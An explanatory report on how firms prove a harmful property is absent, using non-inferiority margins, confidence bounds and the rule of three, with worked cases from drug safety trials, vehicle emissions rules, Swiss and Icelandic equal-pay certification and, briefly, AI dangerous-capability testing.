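# Proving that a harmful property is absent: equal pay, drug safety, vehicle emissions and dangerous AI capabilities

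## What it means to prove that a property is absent

An absence claim is a firm's statement that a harmful property is absent from its product or conduct, or is smaller than a stated size, under stated conditions. Most law does not require such statements. Whoever alleges that an employer underpays women, or that a car pollutes too much, ordinarily has to show it, and if the evidence is thin, the firm can continue as before. Some regulation reverses this burden, so that the firm may not sell its product, or call itself compliant, until it has shown that the harm is absent. Thin evidence should then count against the firm, but whether it does depends on the statistics as much as on the law.

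This report discusses four fields in which firms claim that a harmful property is absent. In equal pay, that property is usually the adjusted pay gap, the difference between men's and women's pay that remains after accounting for job, experience and other accepted factors. According to the Swiss company Loyco, Swiss employers with more than 100 staff must analyse this gap every four years and have an independent body check the result. Iceland required firms to obtain a certificate until it abolished that duty on 1 September 2026.

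A company that wants to sell a medicine must show that the drug works and does no unacceptable damage. Makers of diabetes drugs, for example, have had to rule out an increase in heart attacks and strokes above a set limit. Car makers must show that exhaust gases stay below legal limits, in new cars and in cars already on the road. Volkswagen passed the official test for years with cars whose software detected when they were being tested.

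Developers of large AI models test whether their models have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and publish claims that a model lacks them. The evidence is often a set of test results in which the dangerous outcome never occurred.

### Why "no significant effect" is weak evidence

A statistical test starts by assuming a null hypothesis, which in ordinary research is that there is no difference. The researcher rejects it only if the data would be surprising were it true. By convention, a result is "significant" when chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A non-significant result means only that the researcher could not reject the null hypothesis. There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

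Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet: the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, an injection that seals the vein. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but they had enrolled only 100 patients when their own calculation called for 1,800. A study's power is the probability that it reaches the conclusion it was designed to reach when that conclusion is true. This trial's power was 5%, so it would have missed a difference large enough to matter to patients nineteen times in twenty. A test at the 5% level finds a difference 5% of the time even when there is none, so the trial could hardly tell a real difference from none. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the data leave plausible at that confidence, included differences in cure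 rate of up to 20 percentage points.

This was not an isolated case. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 "negative" trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, so doctors were slow to see the treatment's value, but the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

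The usual presumption of no harm gives a firm that wants to avoid finding harm an incentive to run a small study, since that is the cheapest way to get a reassuring result.

### Reversing the presumption

The remedy is to presume the harm and make the firm's data refute it. Nobody can refute a harm of every size, however small, so the first step is to choose a margin, the largest amount of the harmful property that still counts as absent. Write *d* for the true increase in harm that the product causes and *M* for the margin. The two presumptions then look like this:

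- ordinary test: presume *d* = 0, and conclude that there is harm if the data contradict this;
- non-inferiority test: presume *d* ≥ *M*, and conclude that harm of that size is absent if the data contradict this.

In practice the researcher computes a confidence interval for *d*. Its upper end, the upper confidence bound, is the largest value of *d* that is plausible given the data. The claim stands if this bound is below *M* and fails if it is above, whatever the best estimate is.

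FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, applies this rule to a new drug's benefit compared with that of an established drug. In one example, the new drug fails even though the estimated difference between the drugs is zero, because the interval is wide and crosses the margin. In another, the whole interval lies on the unfavourable side of zero, which shows that the new drug is worse, but it passes because the interval stops short of the margin. An ordinary test for a difference would have given the opposite result in both cases.

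The same logic applies to harm. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the term "non-inferior safety" for evidence that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptably large amount. For a claim that two treatments are equivalent, the agency wants both ends of the confidence interval inside the margin. The octreotide trial could have met that standard only with a margin of more than 20 percentage points, which is too wide for any doctor to call the treatments equal.

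The result depends on the margin *M*, which statistics alone cannot determine. The European Medicines Agency's older *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* told firms to fix the margin in the protocol, before the data come in, and to justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds. It added that no rule covers every situation. The Swiss pay test uses a margin of 5%, but SGB's *Überprüfung der Höhe der Toleranzschwelle von Logib* (2023), a letter from the Swiss trade union federation, argues that the figure has no scientific basis and served mainly to win political acceptance.

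### Two errors, and who bears them

Any pass-or-fail test can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a product that has the harmful property, and this false certification harms patients, employees or people breathing the air. It can also fail a harmless product, which hurts the firm and anyone who would have benefited from the product.

With a fixed amount of data, a stricter rule makes false certification rarer and wrongful failure more common. More data can reduce both. Drug regulators set the rate of false certification and leave the firm to control the rate of wrongful failure. Under the European Medicines Agency's rule, a drug whose true harm sits exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, however small the trial. A larger trial increases power, which here means the probability that a harmless drug passes. A firm that enrolls too few patients therefore mostly hurts its own chances,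 whereas under the ordinary test a small trial works in its favor.

This protection works against small samples, which widen the interval and so make it harder for the firm to pass, but not against an insensitive test. Suppose that half the patients in a safety trial stop taking the pills without telling anyone. The drug's measured harm shrinks towards zero, the interval shifts with it, and a dangerous drug may pass even if the trial is large. The European Medicines Agency uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a difference if one exists, and warns that a trial without it is more likely to produce a false finding of non-inferiority. Poor trial conduct gives the firm no such advantage when the aim is to show that one drug is better than another. US rules have recognised the problem since 1985. The FDA notes that two drugs may perform alike because both worked or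 because neither did.

### Zero events and the rule of three

Often the evidence for absence is a run of trials in which the harmful event never happened. The upper confidence bound then takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that the event has the same unknown probability *p* in every trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

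(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

Under the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983, the 95% upper bound on an event's rate after n trials without the event is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for more than 30 cases and aimed it at surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 6%. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a developer needs 299 responses, all harmless, to keep the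 chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%.

The 300-trial example also illustrates the two errors. If the regulator passes a product only when no event occurs, a product with a true rate of 1% passes with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, as intended. A product with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the margin, passes with probability 0.999^300, or 74%, so about one such product in four fails. If the regulator instead required 473 trials and allowed one event, the 1% product would still pass about 5% of the time, but the 0.1% product would pass 92% of the time. The main advantage of the zero-event rule is that it needs fewer trials.

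The bound also covers only one kind of event, named in advance. A firm that wants to bound every hazard that did not appear has more chances to be wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple correction that raises the 95% bound from about 3/*n* to ln(*m*/0.05)/*n* when there are *m* possible hazards. For 20 hazards and 300 trials, that is 2%, twice the bound for one hazard. The paper then derives tighter bounds, but it also proves that no universally valid method can avoid this kind of growth.

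Bayesian statisticians, who combine the data with a prior judgement of what is plausible, have a different complaint. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious upper bound can lead to worse decisions when someone later treats it as an estimate. After 300 clean trials, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.33%, a third of the bound, and another standard "uninformative" prior gives 0.17%. The paper recommends using all the available information and being "candid" rather than "conservative". That seems right for a hospital deciding which operation to offer. It is harder to accept when the party choosing the prior wants to pass, and a bound that needs no prior at least leaves less to argue about.

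### Legal burden and statistical burden

The legal burden of producing data is separate from the statistical burden, which determines who loses when the data are ambiguous. A legislature can put the legal burden on the firm while a technical annex leaves the statistical burden on the public.

Under the 07 series of amendments to UN Regulation 83, an emissions rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a car maker had to show that its production met the limits. Inspectors measured three cars and, if the result was unclear, added more one at a time, up to 32. The regulation set the cut-offs so that a production run in which 40% of the cars were defective would pass 95% of the time. A run with 65% defective still had a 10% chance of passing. If the count reached 32, the run could pass even with average emissions slightly above the limit, measured on the logarithmic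 scale that the test used.

For cars already in use, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 692/2008* (2008) required the authority to begin its audit with the manufacturer's own data, which could come from as few as three vehicles per family of similar models. If the authority then tested cars itself, it had to consult the manufacturer on which ones to test. The manufacturer could attend the tests and take apart a car that exceeded the limit. If it found a cause that was not its fault, such as the wrong fuel, the result no longer counted. Newer rules apply to cars approved since 2019, and in the UK the Vehicle Certification Agency must now do part of the checking itself, according to its *In-Service Conformity (ISC)*.

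Until 2023, an employer failed the Swiss pay test only if its adjusted gap exceeded 5% "by a statistically significant amount" (Federal Office for Gender Equality, 2023). The starting presumption was therefore a gap of 5% or less. In *Kurzgutachten zur Rolle und Notwendigkeit von zwei Signifikanztests*, an opinion for the same office, Chávez-Juárez (2023) reported that 81% of firms passed and that almost 40% of those had an estimated gap above 5%. Some experts defended this significance test as an allowance for factors that the pay model leaves out. Chávez-Juárez answered that leaving out a factor biases the estimate, and therefore also any significance test based on it.

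The office has since changed the rule. In Federal Office for Gender Equality's *Methodological approach of Logib Modules 1 and 2* (2024), a firm fails if its estimated gap is above 5% and differs significantly from zero. Chávez-Juárez had put the pass rate under such a rule at about 60%. This is stricter, but the presumption is still that there is no gap. Four invented firms show how far both versions are from a reversed test, which a firm passes only if the upper end of its interval is below 5%:

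| Firm | Estimated gap | 95% interval | Swiss rule until 2023 | Current Swiss rule | Gap of 5% or more presumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2% | 0% to 4% | pass | pass | pass |
| Medium | 8% | 4% to 12% | pass | fail | fail |
| Small | 8% | −2% to 18% | pass | pass | fail |
| Small | 2% | −8% to 12% | pass | pass | fail |

The small employer in the last row is the best argument for leniency. A drug company that needs a narrower interval can enrol more patients, but a small employer cannot hire people just to improve its statistics. Under a reversed test, this one would fail even if its estimated gap were zero. A regulator may reasonably decide not to fail it, but the finding would then be only that nobody detected a gap, and the data would not support a certificate of equal pay.

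### What an absence claim has to state

A reader can judge an absence claim only if it states five things:

1. The property, defined closely enough that two people would count the same cases. "Fair pay" will not do; an adjusted gap with a list of the accepted factors will.
2. The margin, with the reason for it and the date on which the firm fixed it. A margin that the firm chose after seeing the data is worth very little.
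3. The confidence, meaning the bound itself, its level and the number of trials behind it. "No cases observed" has no meaning until the reader knows whether that was in 30 trials or 30,000.
4. The test conditions: which version of the product the testers used, in what setting, and what reason there is to think that the test would have caught the harm. Volkswagen's cars did meet the limits, in the laboratory.
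5. Who checked, which covers who picked the sample, who ran the test and who outside the firm saw the raw results, including any that the firm excluded.

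## How drug regulators set a margin and size the study

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. In 1937, a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and the syrup killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company to test it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to send their safety evidence to the FDA first, but they could start selling if the agency did not object in time. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. A maker now needs the FDA's explicit approval and must also prove that the drug works.

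Neither law sets a maximum acceptable risk or the number of patients who must take a drug before its maker can call it safe. The FDA has had to decide both separately for each harm. It was unusually precise about two harms: heart attacks and strokes caused by diabetes drugs, and dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

### Why diabetes drugs needed a separate heart test

People with type 2 diabetes have too much sugar in their blood, which over the years damages the small vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The FDA approves diabetes drugs if they lower HbA1c, a blood measurement that reflects average sugar levels over the previous two or three months. A lower HbA1c is good evidence of less damage to small vessels. But it is a poor guide to heart attacks and strokes, and most people with diabetes die of cardiovascular disease.

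A background paper from the FDA (2018) lists several treatments that lowered blood sugar but seemed to harm the heart. In a trial published in 1970, patients on tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. In trials of muraglitazar, which the FDA never approved, 35 of 2,374 patients (1.5%) died or had a heart attack or stroke, against 9 of 1,351 (0.7%) in the comparison groups.

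The case of rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, forced the agency to act. In May 2007 a meta-analysis pooling 42 trials linked the drug to heart attacks. *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance* (Kazi, 2007) reports an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attacks (95% interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (0.98 to 2.74). An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio when events are rare, and 1 means no difference. By the ordinary test, only the first result counts as harm, and only narrowly. The FDA restricted sales. Its review eventually found neither a cardiovascular benefit nor a risk, according to AJMC's *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials Now a Mainstay of ADA Sessions*, but by then doctors had switched to other drugs. Diabetes trials of that period recorded too few heart attacks to settle the question.

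In July 2008 an FDA advisory committee voted 14 to 2 that every new diabetes drug should require long-term evidence on cardiovascular risk, whether or not its early trials had given cause for concern. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the guidance that followed in December, set two limits for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the risk ratio. It had to be below 1.8 before the drug could be approved. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the maker could sell the drug but had to run a further trial to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the drug generally needed no further trial. FDA guidance is only a recommendation, but the trial after approval was compulsory under a 2007 law.

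The guidance also warned makers not to rely on the upper bound alone. An estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8, because the lower end of the interval would then be above 1.25 and the data would show a real increase in risk.

### From a margin to a number of events

The precision of a risk ratio depends on the number of heart attacks and strokes in the trial, and hardly at all on the number of patients who stay well. Suppose that two groups of equal size have *D* events between them and that the drug has no effect, so that each group can expect about *D*/2. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because its errors are roughly symmetrical. Its variance is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the two counts:

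variance ≈ 1/(*D*/2) + 1/(*D*/2) = 4/*D*, so the standard error is 2/√*D*

The upper confidence bound lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, and the drug passes if that bound is below ln *M*, where *M* is the margin. But the estimate itself varies by chance. Even for a harmless drug, whose true log ratio is zero, the estimate will be more than 1.28 standard errors too high in one trial out of ten. For the drug to pass in the other nine, which is 90% power, both distances have to fit below the margin:

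(1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√*D* = ln *M*

*D* = 4(1.96 + 1.28)²/(ln *M*)²

The logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588, which gives 122 events. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262, which gives 611. Lisa Yanoff of the FDA gave the same numbers in a set of slides that opens with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018), and converted them into years of treatment, on the assumption that 3% of patients have an event each year:

| Upper bound to exclude | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Highest estimate that passes |
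|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 2,933 | 1.32 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

Moving the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 makes the trial five times as large, and moving it from 1.8 to 1.1 makes it 38 times as large. Healthier patients have fewer events, and at a rate of 1% a year every figure in the third column triples. The guidance therefore asked makers to enrol older patients and patients with advanced disease or weak kidneys, who would also be taking the drug once it was on sale. Most of the trials that followed ran until a set number of events had occurred, so a low event rate made a trial longer but did not reduce its power.

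The same formula gives the chance that a harmful drug passes. A drug that truly raises the risk by 43%, the figure first estimated for rosiglitazone, would meet the 1.8 limit about one time in four with 122 events, and the 1.3 limit less than one time in a thousand with 611 events. A drug that raises the risk by only 10% would meet the 1.3 limit slightly more than half the time with 611 events. The 1.8 limit, applied before approval, mainly kept out drugs that come close to doubling the risk, and the FDA relied on the later trial to catch the rest.

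### Who chose 1.3, and what it permits

In 2018, the FDA recalled that most members of the 2008 committee had thought an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable. The final limit of 1.3 is the midpoint of that range. The first limit, 1.8, is looser than the majority favoured, but it let a maker apply for approval after about 4,000 patient-years instead of 20,000. The guidance does not explain how the FDA derived either limit.

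Whether a ratio of 1.3 is small depends on how common the event is. If 3% of patients have a heart attack or stroke each year without the drug, a ratio of 1.3 adds 9 events per 1,000 patients per year, and a ratio of 1.8 adds 24. Among a million such patients, a drug at the stricter limit of 1.3 would cause 9,000 extra events a year. Most drugs that pass are much safer than that, since a drug at the limit has only a 2.5% chance of passing, but the FDA accepted that a passing study might not rule out an increase almost this large.

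Margins tend to be wider when the firm proposes them. *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials*, an analysis of the European Medicines Agency's advice to companies in 2008 and 2009, found that the agency asked for a stricter margin in 40% of its replies on the subject.

A margin can also become looser than intended if fewer patients have events than expected. Suppose a firm expects 10% of the control group to have an event and allows the new treatment 3 percentage points more, a ratio of 1.3. If only 5% of the control group have an event, the same 3 points allow a ratio of 1.6. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated margins from the event rates observed in trials, and the conclusion changed in one trial out of four. The FDA's diabetes limits were ratios, so a low event rate could not loosen them.

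### How a careless trial passes

A well-chosen margin gives little protection if investigators count events badly. Suppose a drug raises the risk of heart attack by half, and a trial records 150 heart attacks in the drug group and 100 in a control group of the same size. The ratio is 1.5 and its upper bound is 1.93, so the drug fails against a margin of 1.8. If doctors also record 100 harmless episodes of chest pain in each group as heart attacks, the counts become 250 and 200, the ratio falls to 1.25, and the upper bound falls to 1.51, so the drug passes. The false events move the ratio towards 1 and also narrow the interval, because the formula includes them in the event counts.

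Diabetes trials before 2008 were open to this kind of error. Investigators reported heart problems according to their own judgement, and reporting practices differed between hospitals and regions. The guidance therefore asked for an independent committee to judge every possible event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Makers also had to supply the data sets behind the analysis so others could verify it.

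The formula also sets no minimum duration, only a number of events. A maker could collect 611 events by treating a huge number of patients for a few months, and the trial would miss a harm that takes years to develop. The guidance suggested a minimum of two years for this reason, although the trial of one drug, alogliptin, followed its patients for only a year and a half on average.

### What the trials found

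By October 2018, drug makers had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. The figures below come from the slides that Chong introduced. The events counted are heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, plus hospital stays for unstable angina in the lixisenatide trial.

| Drug | Patients | Average follow-up (years) | Events | Risk ratio (95% interval, 98% for alogliptin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
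| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 2.1 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) |
| Alogliptin | 5,380 | 1.5 | 621 | 0.96 (0.80–1.16) |
| Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 2.1 | 805 | 1.02 (0.89–1.17) |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 3.1 | 772 | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 3.8 | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) |
| Semaglutide | 3,297 | 2.1 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58–0.95) |
| Canagliflozin | 10,142 | 3.6 | 1,011 | 0.86 (0.75–0.97) |
| Exenatide | 14,752 | 3.2 | 1,744 | 0.91 (0.83–1.00) |

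Every upper bound is below 1.3. For four drugs it is also below 1, so the trials of those drugs showed a benefit, although they were designed to exclude a harm. Cardiovascular causes killed 3.7% of patients taking empagliflozin, compared with 5.9% of those taking placebo.

Saxagliptin shows how misleading a small number of events can be. Its trials before approval produced only 40 events, and the estimated odds ratio of 0.52 suggested that the drug halved the risk. With 1,222 events, the ratio was 1.00. Before alogliptin's large heart trial began to report, the drug's original late-stage trials had produced 18 events. With so few, even an estimated ratio of 1 would have had an upper bound of about 2.5.

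The large trials also revealed harms that earlier studies had missed. Hospital admissions for heart failure were 27% more common on saxagliptin (confidence interval 7% to 51%). Complications of diabetic eye disease were 76% more common on semaglutide, and patients on canagliflozin had more amputations of toes, feet and legs. The drugs still passed because the limit applied only to heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. A finding of "no excess cardiovascular risk" therefore didn't rule out a higher risk of heart failure, as saxagliptin showed.

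### The cost, and the FDA's change of course

Companies seldom publish the budgets of their trials, so the effort they take is better measured in patients and years of follow-up. Together, the eight trials enrolled more than 72,000 people and followed them for roughly 200,000 patient-years.

In the decade after 2008, the FDA approved thirteen new diabetes drugs other than insulins. Critics had warned in 2008 that the new standard would kill the development of diabetes drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts (Part 3)* (2018). When the FDA's advisers met again in October 2018, nearly all of them thought the guidance had done good, but they were split on whether to keep it. AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes* reports that the committee voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring companies to rule out an unacceptable increase in risk for every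 new drug, and that members on both sides wanted changes.

The argument for dropping the rule was that eight large trials had tested for a harm and found none, so another drug of the same type would probably be safe too, and a company could spend the money on something else. A company could still run a trial if early studies showed a warning sign. But early studies with only 18 or 40 events were too small to show one. The eight results also don't prove that the rule had no effect, since it may have led companies to drop doubtful drugs before the expensive trial.

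The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020 because none of the trials had found an increased risk of the kind it was written to exclude. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft that replaced it, has no margin. It asks instead for a minimum amount of experience with the drug before approval:

- 4,000 patient-years of treatment in the late-stage trials;
- 1,500 patients treated for at least a year, and 500 for at least two;
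- 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have heart disease or kidney disease.

Independent reviewers still assess cardiovascular events. The FDA can also ask a drug maker to collect enough events to rule out a stated level of risk, but only where there is a specific concern.

Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs* notes that industry objected to 4,000 patient-years as unnecessarily large and lacking justification. The second objection was reasonable, because anyone can derive 611 events from a margin of 1.3, but the draft does not say how large an increase in risk 4,000 patient-years should exclude. If the control group is as large as the treated group and 1% of patients have an event each year, the trials will produce about 80 events. By the event formula, that is roughly enough to exclude a doubling of the risk, but not a much smaller increase. In May 2026 the FDA still listed the text as a draft that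 was not for implementation, so the old limits had lapsed without a final replacement.

### The thorough QT study and its positive control

Disturbances of heart rhythm need a different kind of test, because trials hardly ever record a case of torsade de pointes, even for drugs that are known to cause it. Torsade is an abnormal rhythm that sometimes causes sudden death, and several drugs have been taken off the market because of it. Drugs can set it off by lengthening the QT interval, the time on an electrocardiogram that the heart's main pumping chambers take to activate and recover electrically. FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators developed with industry, therefore tells drug makers to measure the QT interval, and says that a trial record without torsade is not enough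 to dismiss the risk when other data point to it.

The usual method is a "thorough QT study". Healthy volunteers take the drug, a placebo and a third substance known to lengthen the QT interval. Researchers give well above the normal dose of the drug if that is safe, because some patients will later have unusually high levels in their blood. They correct each QT measurement for heart rate and compute the average difference between drug and placebo at each time after the dose. The drug passes if the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is below 10 milliseconds at the time the difference is largest. With a standard error of 2 milliseconds, an estimate of 6 gives a bound of 9.3 and passes, while an estimate of 7 gives 10.3 and fails.

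Regulators become concerned at an average effect of about 5 milliseconds, and the bound of 10 is meant to give reasonable assurance that the effect is not much larger than that. The figure of 5 comes from experience with earlier drugs, which do not appear to cause torsade when their effect is 5 milliseconds or less. The guideline states that the risk from these drugs may be zero or may only be too small to detect, and that the evidence on drugs between 5 and 20 milliseconds is inconclusive. This margin is better supported by evidence than the 1.3 for diabetes drugs, but it applies to a measurement that predicts the harm imperfectly. Accordingly, a drug that exceeds the bound usually needs only closer heart monitoring in later trials, and it can still be approved.

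The third substance is the positive control, a case known to have the property, which the researchers include to show that the test can detect it. If technicians misread the electrocardiograms or took them at the wrong times, a dangerous drug could look harmless, but the positive control would probably look harmless too. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), the version of the rules that the agency issued in October 2026, sets two conditions:

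1. The study must find that the positive control lengthens the QT interval. The lower bound of its effect has to be above zero.
2. The study must be able to detect an effect as small as about 5 milliseconds. The researchers can show this with a control whose own effect is close to 5, or with a stronger one whose lower bound is above 5.

A positive control with a very strong effect does little to show that a study can detect smaller ones, since even a crude study would detect it. Researchers can then look at times when the effect has partly worn off. The control's effect should also have roughly the usual size and timing, because a weaker effect suggests that the study underestimates effects. The control cannot reveal every mistake. If the dose of the new drug is too low, for instance, the control will still work and the drug will pass even if higher doses are harmful. A developer who tests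 an AI model for a dangerous capability also needs a positive control.

Under the 2026 rules, a maker can model how the QT interval changes with the drug's concentration in the blood, using data from several early studies, instead of comparing averages at each time. It can then omit the positive control if it has tested concentrations well above the highest that patients are likely to reach, commonly twice as high, because an effect that is hard to see at normal levels should be easier to see at higher ones. Where higher doses are unsafe or impossible, reassuring laboratory and animal data can substitute for those tests.

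Without the control, the higher doses or the laboratory data, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that a drug has no effect. If the upper bound is below 10 milliseconds, it accepts only that the true effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 milliseconds, because nobody has shown that the study could detect the effect.

### What trials before approval cannot rule out

For side effects that nobody has predicted, there is no margin and no dedicated study, only the number of people who have taken the drug. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the American edition of an international guideline known as ICH E1, sets the usual numbers for drugs that people take for long periods for conditions that are not life-threatening. In June 2026 EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure*, a page of the European Medicines Agency, still gave the guideline as the version in force.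 The rule of three shows what a clean result would exclude at each level:

| Patients treated | Length of treatment | Upper bound if no patient has the side effect |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Any, including short | 0.2% |
| 300 to 600 | 6 months | 1% to 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 year | 3% |

According to the guideline, 100 patients without a serious side effect give reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no greater than 3%. It also states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise side effects rarer than 1 in 1,000. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of not appearing among 1,500 patients. For one that affects 1 in 10,000, the chance is 86%, yet if a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will have it. The guideline calls for more patients when the drug's benefit is small or when earlier data suggest a delayed harm.

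The missing numbers can come only from use after approval. For a rare and distinctive event such as torsade, reports from doctors may be enough, because the drug probably caused a well-documented case. Reports work badly for common illnesses, because a doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck began selling as Vioxx in 1999, caused this problem. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found roughly four times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen beneficial. The answer came in 2004 from a three-year trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had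 a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event. The risk ratio was 1.92, with an interval of 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew the drug that September, after millions of people had taken it.

A standard programme before approval could hardly have found this. In the placebo group, fewer than 8 patients in 1,000 had such an event each year. If 1,500 people had taken rofecoxib for six months, about 11 would have had one, compared with the normal 6. A trial needs 88 events to rule out a doubling of the risk, which would take more than 11,000 patient-years at the placebo rate. Nobody was required to run such a trial on rofecoxib, and the trial that exposed the risk did so by accident. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a safety trial of a drug already on sale when there are signs of a serious risk, and it used that power to require the diabetes trials after approval.

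## How pay certification separates accepted from unaccepted differences

The size of the equal pay problem depends on which reasons for higher pay one accepts, since an employer may pay an engineer more than a cleaner. In a heart trial, by contrast, the number of heart attacks is settled once a committee has judged the cases. In Iceland in 2023, women earned 21.9% less from work than men, without adjusting for working hours. Per hour, the gap was 9.3%, according to BSRB (2025), a federation of public-sector unions. *Launamunur karla og kvenna*, a set of slides from Hagstofan, Iceland's statistics office, attributes the pay gap mainly to men and women doing different jobs. The central dispute about pay certification is whether this difference in jobs justifies the gap or is part of the problem.

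### What an Icelandic certificate covered

Iceland has had an equal pay law since 1961, but employees who suspected they were underpaid had to bring the case themselves. In 2012 the national standards body published ÍST 85, a voluntary standard for managing pay. Parliament made the standard compulsory for employers with 25 or more staff through Law 56/2017, which took effect on 1 January 2018. According to *Certified Equality*, a Norwegian research report, this shifted the burden of proof to employers, who had to prove that they paid men and women the same for the same job.

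ÍST 85 follows the pattern of ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. Such standards list the procedures that an organisation must have and leave the results to the organisation. An employer went through these steps:

1. It adopted an equal pay policy and sent an equality plan to the Directorate of Equality, the responsible government agency, for approval.
2. It assessed every job on expertise, responsibility, effort and working environment, and grouped jobs of equal value into classes.
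3. It ran a pay analysis, which compared men's and women's pay on the basis of those classes.
4. It documented how it made pay decisions and audited its own system.
5. An outside certification body audited the system and sent its report to the Directorate, which then allowed the employer to display an equal pay symbol.

The certificate lasted three years, with a smaller audit every year. From 2021, private firms with 25 to 49 staff could choose a simpler "confirmation" from the Directorate, which required no outside audit. Employers who did not comply risked a fine of about €400 a day, according to the Scottish Government's *International mechanisms to revalue women's work*. By September 2022 the Directorate had not fined anyone, because the remaining employers were close to finishing. In June 2026, 569 employers with 111,640 staff held certificates.

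No numerical limit applied to the pay gap itself. *Að sníða verkfærið að veruleikanum eða veruleikann að verkfærinu* (Haraldsdóttir, Rafnsdóttir and Jónsdóttir, 2022), the main evaluation of the system, quotes a 2017 ministry document according to which certifiers were to determine only whether an employer's management system met the standard, not whether the employer had a pay gap. Sigurðardóttir (2018), in slides on how to introduce ÍST 85, likewise described the pay analysis as a tool for measuring and setting goals, not as a test that an employer passes or fails.

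The Directorate nevertheless told the public that certified employers "demonstrate that they pay equal wages for the same or equivalent work". The certificate could not support this claim that unequal pay was absent, because it had no margin or confidence bound and the auditor had not been asked to judge the pay gap.

### The regression behind an adjusted gap

To calculate an adjusted pay gap, an analyst usually fits a regression, a formula that predicts each person's pay from several factors at once. A simple version looks like this:

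ln(pay) = *a* + *b* × woman + *c* × job score + *d* × experience + remainder

The factor "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the ones that make the remainders, the part of pay that the formula cannot predict, as small as possible overall. The number *b* is the difference in log pay between a woman and a man with the same job score and experience. If *b* is −0.05, women earn e^−0.05 ≈ 0.951 times as much as comparable men, so the adjusted gap is 4.9%.

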